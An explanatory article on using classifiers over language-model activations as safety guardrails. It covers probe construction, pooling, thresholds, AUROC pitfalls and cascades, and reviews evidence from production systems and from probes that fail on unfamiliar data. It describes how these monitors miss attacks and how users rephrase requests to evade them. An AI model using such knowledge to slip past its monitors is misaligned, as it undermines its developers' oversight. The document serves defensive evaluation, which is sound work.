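# Classifiers on model activations as safety guardrails: what must be validated before using them in a new domain

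## How a classifier on a model's activations works as a guardrail

A guardrail is a check that can block, escalate or log a request or an answer while a language model is in use. Many guardrails are a second language model that processes the conversation and returns a verdict, and the operator pays to run it on every request. A probe is a much cheaper guardrail. It is a very small classifier that uses the first model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while working on a text. The probe can turn these numbers into a score for how likely the text is to be harmful.

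The internal numbers come about as follows. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and sends them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes one vector of numbers for each token. This vector is the token's activation (many papers call it a hidden state). In Llama-3.3-70B, an openly released model from Meta with 80 layers, each activation has 8,192 components. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write the step from one layer to the next as

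$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_t) + \text{MLP}^l(x_t).$$

Layer $l$ takes token $t$'s vector from the layer below and adds two terms to it. The first is the attention term, which brings in information from the tokens up to and including $t$. The second is the output of a small feed-forward network. The last token's activation can therefore carry information about the whole prompt.

Probing began as a research tool. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each of many layers in image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network without influencing it. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe after the first block of layers got 94% of test images wrong and the probe after the last block got 31% wrong, with almost unbroken improvement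 in between. They point out that a layer cannot add information about its input, only rearrange it so that a linear classifier can use it more easily. They also found that an untrained network with random weights already cut the probe error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so a good probe score alone is rather weak evidence about what a network has learned.

Alain and Bengio used classifiers on a network's activations to test whether some part of the network holds information about a given property. Using such a classifier as a guardrail is more demanding, because it has to sort inputs that nobody has labelled, and an operator refuses or allows real requests based on the result.

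### Building a probe

Developers start with labelled texts. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) fitted safety probes to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. The labels determine what a probe can learn to detect, and published probes vary considerably in what they are trained to detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, meaning ones that could have serious consequences. A patient's request for medical advice can be high-stakes without being harmful.

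The developers then run every text through the model once and store the activations from one layer. No theory determines which layer to use. McKenzie and colleagues used cross-validation to choose layer 31 of 80, repeatedly training the classifier on part of the data and testing it on the rest, with a different part held out each time. Schwarz tried every layer of five models and chose a layer about a third of the way up one model and three quarters of the way up another. Wang and colleagues mostly used the last layer.

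The usual classifier is logistic regression. Write $h$ for an activation, $w$ for a list of weights (one for each component) and $b$ for a single number called the bias. The probe computes

$$z = w^\top h + b, \qquad p = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The number $z$ is the logit, and the function $\sigma$ converts it into a score $p$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimize a total penalty. A harmful example adds $-\log p$ to the penalty and a harmless one adds $-\log(1-p)$, so a score of 0.88 adds 0.13 if the text was harmful and 2.1 if it was harmless.

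A difference-of-means probe needs no such optimisation. One averages the activations of the harmful texts, averages those of the harmless texts, and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad s = v^\top h.$$

The score $s$ measures how far an activation lies along the line from the harmless average towards the harmful one. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) gives a reason to prefer this difference-of-means method to logistic regression. When an irrelevant feature of the texts partly overlaps with the target direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the overlap, while the difference of means stays on the target direction. The two methods were about equally accurate in that paper's tests on true and false statements. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies the difference of means to grammatical and ungrammatical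 sentences and sets the boundary at a score of zero. Safety probes usually have a more carefully chosen boundary.

Both formulas score a single vector, whereas a request has many tokens. Pooling is the rule that turns the per-token activations or scores into one score for the whole text. For a text of $T$ tokens, mean pooling averages the logits and maximum pooling keeps the highest:

$$z_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(w^\top h_t + b\right), \qquad z_{\text{max}} = \max_{t}\left(w^\top h_t + b\right).$$

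Some developers skip pooling and score the last token alone, on the grounds that its activation already draws on everything before it.

### A worked example

Suppose activations had only two components, and take weights $(2,-1)$ and a bias of $-1$. (A difference-of-means fit would give the same weights if harmful activations averaged $(2,0)$ and harmless ones $(0,1)$.) A text has three tokens:

| Token | Activation | Logit |
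|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 |

Mean pooling gives a logit of $(1-2+2)/3 \approx 0.33$ and a score of about 0.58. Maximum pooling gives a logit of 2 and a score of about 0.88. With a threshold of 0.7, the guardrail flags the text under maximum pooling but not under mean pooling. An operator who changes the pooling rule therefore has to set the threshold again.

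Averaging the token scores can miss a short harmful passage in a long, mostly ordinary text, while taking the maximum can flag a whole text because of one token with an abnormally high score. Developers have built several compromises between the two rules, mainly for long inputs.

"Maximum" can also refer to the activations rather than the token logits. Schwarz takes the largest value of each activation component across the tokens and then scores the resulting vector. In the example, both methods give a logit of 2 because token 3 has the largest value in both components (token 2 ties with it in one). Without token 3, the highest token logit is 1, but the vector of largest components is $(1,1)$, which has a logit of 0. With mean pooling and a linear probe, averaging before or after scoring gives the same result, so one can average the activations first and score once.

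### Thresholds and false alarms

The threshold is the score above which the guardrail acts. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guardrail flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that it flags. Harmful inputs that it doesn't flag are misses. The probe's operating point is the pair of rates that actually result at the chosen threshold.

Researchers set thresholds in different ways. Schwarz used the fifth percentile of the scores of another 100 harmful requests, aiming for a detection rate of about 95% without limiting the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, whatever the resulting detection rate. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, minimised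 a weighted sum of error rates in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about cybersecurity.

The heavy weight on ordinary traffic makes sense because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a guardrail flags 43% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had these rates when detecting high-stakes conversations. Out of a million requests, the guardrail would catch 43 of the 100 harmful ones and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones. Refusing every flagged request would make for a bad product, and McKenzie and colleagues concluded that their probes could not stand alone where false positives directly affect users.

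### Why a probe is cheap, and how a cascade uses one

Most of the computation in classifying a text with a neural network goes into producing good internal vectors for it, and the guarded model already does this to answer. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a mean-pooled probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs 8,192 arithmetic operations per token, one for each component of the activation. A separate text classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, roughly two million times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues more conservatively assume that a probe adds 0.1% to the main model's computation, while a classifier about a quarter of the model's size adds 25%. Their figures are illustrative because the real ones depend on architecture that Anthropic keeps confidential.

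Training a probe also takes little compute once the activations are stored, and a simple probe adds no noticeable delay because its input is available as soon as the model has processed the prompt. These savings depend on the operator having access to the activations. A company that rents a model through an interface that returns only text would have to run a second model to get activations to probe.

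Because a classifier on activations takes little compute, it can serve as the first stage of a cascade, where it screens everything and sends doubtful cases to a classifier that takes more compute. False alarms at the first stage then use some extra computation but do not reach the user. The main argument for this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is that an operator who escalates flagged exchanges instead of refusing them outright can let the first stage flag far more traffic, and can therefore use a weaker classifier there. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The request passes if its score is below the lower one, the guardrail acts at once if the score is above the upper one, and a prompted language model decides the cases in between. McKenzie and colleagues send the cases closest to the median probe score to a larger model and average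 the two scores.

The cost of the simplest version, according to Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, is

$$C_{\text{total}} = C_1 + f\,C_2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. With a probe at 0.1%, a second classifier at 25% and one harmless request in ten going forward, the total is $0.1 + 0.1 \times 25 = 2.6$% of the main model's cost, about a tenth of what the second classifier would cost on all traffic.

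The drawback of this arrangement is that a harmful request with a low probe score never reaches the second stage. If the probe sends 90% of harmful requests to the second stage, and the classifier there catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 81%. A better second stage can raise that figure to at most 90%.

### AUROC and the operating point

Papers on probes mostly report a single number, the AUROC (short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives its definition as a probability. With $S^+$ the score of a random harmful input and $S^-$ that of a random harmless one,

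$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every harmful input scores higher than every harmless one, and 0.5 is what random scoring would give. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it can mislead someone who has to run a probe at a particular threshold.

This example has five harmless texts and four harmful ones, with a threshold of 1.5 on the logit. The table gives their original scores and their scores after adding 2 to each or subtracting 2 from each.

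| Change | Harmless scores | Harmful scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 2, 3, 4 | 0.95 | 0% | 75% |
| Add 2 | −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2.5, 4, 5, 6 | 0.95 | 40% | 100% |
| Subtract 2 | −5, −4, −3, −2, −1 | −1.5, 0, 1, 2 | 0.95 | 0% | 25% |

There are 20 ways to pair a harmful text with a harmless one, and the harmful text scores higher in 19 of them. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change this, so the AUROC stays at 19/20. But if the threshold stays fixed, the shift can make the guardrail useless by causing it to flag too many texts or too few.

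This happens with real probes. Shire and Kim froze probes and their thresholds, replaced the underlying language model with a related version, and measured the probes' performance again. In the worst of their 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across all 18. In a cascade with the illustrative costs above, that rise would increase the cascade's cost from about 0.35% to about 3.9% of the main model's.

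A probe with a high AUROC may also never have worked at a strict threshold. Suppose 5% of harmless texts score above every harmful one and the other 95% score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of harmless texts detects no harmful ones. Gao reports a similar case in tests on software agents, where the AUROC was 0.922 but a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms detected none of the 38 harmful cases. (Gao had required 40 cases in advance, and the AUROC counts single attempts while the alarm rate counts groups of ten.) Cunningham, Peng and colleagues avoid part of the problem by computing the area only over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. This gives weight to the range where an operator would work, but it doesn't show where on the curve a particular threshold will fall.

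### What changes between the laboratory and use

An operator sets the threshold on a calibration set, which contains examples kept apart from the training and test data. The rates measured on this set hold in deployment only to the extent that the traffic resembles it. Any difference between the data used to build a probe and the data it later runs on is called distribution shift, and deployers encounter several kinds.

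The subject matter may be new. A probe fitted to questions about biological weapons may be used to screen questions about computer security, where the vocabulary and the legitimate work are different. Hard negatives, which are harmless inputs that resemble harmful ones, are the difficult part of most new subjects. Kramár and colleagues give the example of a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax exploited a flaw in web software. A student or a defender could easily make that request.

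The form of the input may be new even when the subject is familiar, as when a probe trained on single short prompts is applied to whole code repositories or multi-turn conversations. Kramár and colleagues trained on attack prompts of under 10,000 tokens each and tested on harmless inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Pooling matters a great deal here because it is the step that depends most directly on input length.

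A new version of the model can affect the probe even if the users and their requests stay the same. The same sentence produces different activations in the new model, but the probe's weights were fitted to the old one. Shire and Kim consider a deployer who did not schedule the update and may not know when it arrived.

Finally, some users try to avoid detection. Unlike the other shifts, this one is a response to the guardrail. Users change their requests until one gets through, so a test set collected before deployment is likely to understate the problem. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues concede that the attackers in their data were working against other classifiers, and that probes might do relatively worse when attacked directly.

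Researchers and developers disagree about when to rely on probes. Some say operators should rely on them because they add very little computation and have already worked as part of the guardrails that Anthropic and Google DeepMind built for real traffic. Others say nobody should assume a probe transfers, because Wang and colleagues found that accuracy above 98% on familiar data fell sharply on datasets that were new to the probes. A third view, the closest to that of Gao and of Shire and Kim, is that a deployer may reuse a probe only after testing the alarms it raises at its actual threshold, on the traffic and model version it will be used with.

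## The case for relying on probes: low cost and a production record

People who rely on probes object that a separate safety classifier repeats much of what the guarded model has already computed. Anthropic's summary of its newer guardrails, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes activations as intermediate results that a model normally uses once and discards, so a safety signal taken from them comes "almost for free".

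The second part of the argument is that activations carry information a text classifier misses. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) argue in *Safety Beyond the Interface* that an outsider who attacks a model through its text interface chooses the text and sees the reply. An external guardrail judges the same text, so it gives the defender no information that the attacker lacks, whereas activations do. Anthropic goes further and holds that a model's internal representations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. McKenzie and colleagues are more cautious. They cite earlier research in which targeted attacks, often with access to the model's internals, defeated linear probes, and they consider it risky to base a critical decision on one probe.

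### How large a classifier does a probe replace?

In a 2025 Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared probes on the largest model in a Claude 3 Sonnet family with four smaller models from the family, trained as separate classifiers. On the study's illustrative scale, running these classifiers cost 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much as running the largest model. The training set was the collection of about 70,000 synthetic prompts on biological weapons. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts based on a document that sets out permitted and forbidden content, and the researchers then varied their form, for instance by translating them.

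About 4,000 of the harmful test examples were altered versions of a fixed list of dangerous biology questions. Some of the alterations were of kinds used in the classifiers' training, and others were new. Another 2,500 examples came from red-teamers, people whom a developer invites to break a safeguard, and each had drawn an answer that another classifier flagged as harmful. Many of the harmless examples look harmful, so the researchers expect false-positive rates on this test to be well above those on ordinary traffic.

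The simplest probe averaged the activations over all tokens. A second one, the moving-average probe, learned its weights in the same way but scored each token separately. With $s_t$ the score of token $t$, it computes

$$E_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0,$$

and gives the text the highest $E_t$ it reaches. Suppose 996 tokens of a 1,000-token text score 0.05 each and four consecutive tokens in the middle score 0.9. The mean of the scores is about 0.05. The moving average climbs to 0.48, 0.69, 0.79 and then 0.85 over those four tokens, so the text scores 0.85. A single token at 0.9 would have taken it only to 0.48.

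The third probe, the suffix probe, appends a question about whether the conversation contains harmful biological information and uses the activation at the end of that question. The model must process the extra tokens, which takes more compute and can delay the answer.

| Guardrail | Illustrative added compute | Performance on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | below the smallest separate classifier |
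| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | about level with the moving-average probe |
| Largest model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | about level with the 25% classifier |

The large gap between the first two rows comes from the scoring rule, the only thing that changed. The activations contained the information in both cases, but the mean probe diluted it.

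The last row is a partly retrained model rather than a probe, but it's probably the study's best evidence that the model's existing representations already contain most of what a classifier needs. Retraining one layer of the largest model brought it close to the performance it reached with every layer retrained. Retraining two, four, eight or sixteen layers gave no clear further gain. The partly retrained models also fitted the training data worse than fully trained classifiers with similar test scores. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think the larger model's representations generalise better to unfamiliar inputs, in a way that can't be seen from performance on the training data.

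Using the moving-average probe as the first stage of a cascade cut the cost of running the largest classifier by more than a factor of ten, without a significant loss in performance. Some cascades even did slightly better than the largest classifier alone. The authors attribute this to the two stages making different mistakes, so that a lenient first stage removes many more false alarms than real detections.

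The red-teamers attacked Claude 3.5 models, but the probes used activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, so nobody attacked the probes directly. The authors therefore ask for direct red-teaming before anyone deploys the method, especially in cascades, where an attacker has to fool only the first stage.

### One label for an exchange, a score at every token

In Anthropic's next system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the probe now judges the request and the answer together while the model is still writing, so the guardrail can stop an answer partway. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues had labels only for whole exchanges, and ordinary training applies each exchange's label to every position. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later, that opening is labeled harmful once and harmless once. The probe then learns to score it 0.5, and in use it would give ordinary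 openings scores that are too high.

The researchers made two changes. They first average the logit over the last $M$ tokens, with $M = 16$, so that one token with a freakish activation can't stop an answer:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

If a token with a logit of 10 turns up in a run of tokens at −5, the average only rises to about −4.1. (In deployment they use a moving average like the one above, which needs one stored number instead of the last sixteen.)

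They then weight the penalty at each position by how strongly the probe suspects harm there. With $\ell$ the usual logistic penalty, $y$ the label and $\tau$ a constant that they set to 1,

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big).$$

For example, an exchange might have 100 positions, with a smoothed logit of −5 for the first 90 and 3 for the last 10.

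| Label of the exchange | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.51 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.31 | 3.04 |

If the exchange turned harmful at position 91, the probe has scored every position correctly. Equal weights still produce a large penalty, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the opening's scores up. Softmax weights give the opening only 0.3% of the total weight, so the probe can keep scoring it as harmless. If the whole exchange was harmless, the last ten scores are a false alarm that would have cut off a good answer, and softmax weights penalise it about ten times as heavily as equal weights do. Weighting by the size of the logit, ignoring its sign, wouldn't work because the confident, correct scores of −5 would again count heavily.

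To test these choices, the researchers trained probes on Claude Sonnet 4, joining the activations of all its layers into one vector. The test set had about 7,000 red-team exchanges on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from people whose exchanges were not in the training data. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of attacks the probes missed, and using both reduced it most. Averaging over many more than sixteen tokens increased the number again.

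Probing all layers also helped, reducing the share of successful attacks to about 1.4%. Every smaller selection of layers did worse. The extra computation is still negligible, at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model.

The probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than one about a third that size. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than those classifiers did. That is a weakness in a biology guardrail, because working scientists send such requests, and a threshold set on general chat doesn't account for these false positives.

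### Combining the probe with a text classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether activations add a signal by comparing how a probe and text classifiers rank attacks. If a probe only reproduced a text classifier's judgement with less compute, the two would rank attacks in much the same order. The probe's ranking matched the Haiku-based classifier's less closely than the smaller text classifier's did. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier also let fewer attacks through than using either alone, and clearly fewer than combining two text classifiers.

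The researchers chose the best mixing weight on the test set, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well, so this choice explains little of the gain. More seriously, the two text classifiers may resemble each other because both are Anthropic models with the same training data, not because both work from text. A text classifier from another developer might have disagreed with them as usefully as the probe did.

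The deployed system works as follows. A linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier examines the exchange too, and the final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The probe's output therefore still has slightly more than half the weight in the decision after it triggers the larger classifier. In the offline tests, this kind of cascade outperformed the Haiku-based classifier alone and cost a hundredth as much to run.

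### What the production figures measure

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four systems. The first uses separate classifiers for requests and answers, and the second uses a single classifier for the whole exchange. The third uses a cascade of two text classifiers, and the fourth combines that cascade with a probe.

| System | Compute relative to the first | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
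|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

These rows come from the preprint. Its abstract and the one in the proceedings of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, both report a 40-fold cost reduction, a 0.05% refusal rate and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. All three figures belong to the last row. The row above it covers text classifiers without a probe, and works out to a 5.4-fold cost reduction with 0.036% refusals.

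The 40-fold reduction is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of any system in the table. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the first system and about 8-fold relative to the cascade without a probe, the comparison that comes closest to isolating the probe's effect. Anthropic puts the added compute at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic, where the original classifiers had added 23.7%.

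The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which Anthropic ran the guardrail on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and recorded its decisions without acting on them. Because the system flagged only 0.05% of all traffic, false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic, a strong result that doesn't require labeling the exchanges. The deployment didn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

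Anthropic also describes this refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's, which an earlier paper reported as 0.38%. But Anthropic's reimplementation of that generation had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and compared with that rate, the drop is about a third. The cascade without a probe also refused slightly less than the one with it. On these figures, the probe made the guardrail much cheaper to run, but there is no sign that it reduced refusals.

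During the same month, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Out of a million exchanges, it would send 55,000 to the second classifier, and the full system would flag 500. If the probe had acted alone at that threshold, it would have stopped about 110 times as many exchanges as the full system flagged. The 0.05% rate therefore depends on using both classifiers, and an operator who uses only the probe shouldn't expect to match it.

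The evidence on missed attacks comes from red-teaming, which Anthropic estimates at 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. Participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions and could earn up to $35,000. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found one such attack, after 30 hours. Nobody found a single attack that worked on all eight questions.

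This is far more adversarial testing than any academic probe has had, and it addresses the main reservation about the 2025 study. The ranking in the table is less certain. If discoveries occur at random, one in 198,000 attempts is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate anywhere between about 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand, which includes the rate in every row. Anthropic also replaced half the questions in the later campaigns, gave participants test questions with marking criteria, and raised the top reward. So the figures support the claim that the cascade with a probe is hard to break, but they are only weak evidence that it is harder to break than the cascade without one.

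### Results on open models

Academic studies lack production traffic, but other people can check them, and some test probes on data that the developers didn't build. McKenzie and colleagues come closest to testing reuse. They trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations using only examples written by GPT-4o, and removed examples that could be classified from a few telltale words. They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, doctor-patient dialogues, posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses software tools. The average AUROC was above 0.91, similar to the scores of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters that the researchers had prompted or fine-tuned for the task.

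That's a good result for probes that had never seen the target data, but the test sets were fairly clean. GPT-4o labelled them too, and the researchers dropped every example that it rated in the middle of the scale or labelled with low confidence. Human annotators largely agreed with the remaining labels. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model classifier detected 55%, even though their AUROC was equal. Single words could also mislead the probe. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted "emergency".

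Further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook the best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data remained useful even with 256 local examples. The researchers didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra training, so it's unclear which kind of classifier gains more from it. In practice, a probe built elsewhere may be a good starting point for one fitted to local data.

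Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. They took the last token's activation at the final layer and trained a small neural network on it. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct (precision) and the detection rate (recall) into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

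| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate if half the test set were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, direct requests | 0.997 | 0.985 | 99.1% | 0.3% |
| BeaverTails | 0.841 | 0.814 | 82.7% | 15% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.858 | 0.814 | 83.5% | 13% |

The last column, calculated from the first two, is included because an F1 of 83% sounds more usable than it is. A guardrail that blocked 15% of harmless requests would be unusable on its own.

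On AEGIS 2.0, the network scored higher than several guard models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including WildGuard at 81.9% and LlamaGuard3 at 77.3%. On BeaverTails, it scored below WildGuard and well below the best model, BeaverDam, at 89.9%. Khatri and colleagues took the other models' scores from other papers, and their classifier had the advantage of training on examples from the same collections as the test. The 99% figure is for plainly worded requests, since they left out the adversarial part of WildJailbreak. They conclude that safety information is linearly separable in the activations, but the success of a six-layer network with 12.6 million parameters doesn't establish this, because such a network could separate the classes even if no straight boundary did. The speed result is less disputable, since the classifier ran in under a millisecond, against 50 to 500 milliseconds for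 a typical answer.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team arrived at probes while trying to show the value of a rival method, the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The team hoped that a classifier using a handful of these features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new data. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on detecting harmful intent, using activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

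The team trained on 4,046 prompts, which paired harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. The 3,850 out-of-distribution prompts came from different collections, including one of requests that look toxic but aren't, and used disguises held back from training. The team also made hard negatives, which kept the harmful wording but changed the task, for example by asking only for synonyms of the key words. A classifier that reacts to alarming vocabulary should wrongly flag these prompts.

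The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, including on the new data. A classifier with one dictionary feature couldn't fit the training set. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new prompts, and retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues were surprised at how well the linear probes did and expect them to be useful for cheap monitoring. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper, also found no consistent gain from sparse autoencoders over simple baselines.

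Before comparing the methods, the team used the sparse autoencoder to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets, and then removed those differences. The team acknowledges that the linear probes might otherwise have learned them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that comparisons like these may understate the value of sparse autoencoders because they use well-labelled data with little distribution shift. The same conditions may also make linear probes look better than they are.

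Probes' success at detecting harmful intent doesn't carry over to every property. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) studies probes that detect whether a question can be answered from the information given. Linear probes beat autoencoder features within a domain, but the linear probes' performance varied widely on four other datasets.

It's also uncertain whether a probe that works well shows that the model represents harm as such. Smith and colleagues think Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent and that the probe may blend many other concepts. In the discussion of their post, Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that a probe used only to sort inputs is just a classifier and shouldn't count as interpretability. One commenter reported that linear probes classify well but mostly fit spurious correlations. This matters to an operator when the traffic changes,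 because a blend of concepts that tracks harm in one collection of texts may not track it in another.

### From biology to cybersecurity

By 2026 developers were using probes against cyber misuse as well as biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a cyber guardrail with the same design, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a language-model classifier. The two verdicts together determine whether to block. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the cyber chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also lists probes as the means of monitoring cyber misuse. Google DeepMind's work on Gemini probes covers cyber misuse too, so Anthropic isn't the only developer that trusts the technique.

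For its cyber classifiers, Anthropic kept the design of its biology classifiers but assembled a new dataset of forbidden cyber exchanges. It repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. Reusing the biology classifiers would have been much less work. Anthropic doesn't present this choice in the card as evidence about whether probes transfer, and a company with its resources might build new data even if the old probe worked tolerably. The choice is still relevant because Anthropic has the longest published record of any developer.

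The production figures have the same limit. In the shadow deployment, the probe used Sonnet 4.5's activations to screen Sonnet 4.5's own traffic, and the red-teamers attacked it with questions from the domain it was built for. A hospital or bank that uses such a probe in its own domain has no equivalent of the 0.05% figure or the 1,736 hours of red-teaming. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also recommend that anyone rebuilding the whole system test it end to end, because bugs in the surrounding software sometimes let attacks through however good the classifier is.

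What a classifier should block can change even within one domain. Opus 5's safeguards block the same kinds of exchange as those of an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, except that Anthropic now lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs. A classifier that correctly flagged requests to search source code under the old rule would now raise false alarms on the same requests.

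## The case against assuming transfer: probes that learn the dataset

Sceptics argue that a probe's test scores are a poor guide to its performance on unfamiliar traffic because of how researchers usually assemble test data. Researchers take harmful prompts from one public collection and harmless prompts from another, train a probe on most of both, and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the probe can tell the two collections apart. Because the collections usually differ in phrasing, length and subject as well as harmfulness, the probe can score highly by detecting any consistent difference between them.

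Suppose every harmful training prompt is a question and every harmless one is an instruction.

| Prompt | In the training data | Probe that detects harm | Probe that detects questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question | yes | flags | flags |
| Harmless instruction | yes | passes | passes |
| Harmless question | no | passes | flags |
| Harmful instruction | no | flags | passes |

A test set held out from the same two collections as the training data contains only harmful questions and harmless instructions, so a probe that detects harm and a probe that detects questions both score 100% on it. Testers need harmless questions or harmful instructions to find out which probe they have.

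### From 99% to zero

Wang and colleagues tested probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which places its boundary as far as possible from the closest examples on either side. They used at most 500 prompts from each dataset.

The first test used a mix of one harmful dataset and one harmless one, with a fifth of the prompts held out. Accuracy, the share of all held-out prompts (harmful and harmless) that the probe classified correctly, was above 98% for every combination.

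They then trained probes on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions, plus either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two collections of harmful prompts. They tested these probes on three collections not used in training. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, so accuracy on it is the share of prompts the probe classifies as harmless. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them is the detection rate. The table gives five of the 14 combinations, with the Dolly figures converted to false-positive rates.

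| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar data | Dolly, flagged | HarmBench, detected | AdvBench, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-3-27b | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
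| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

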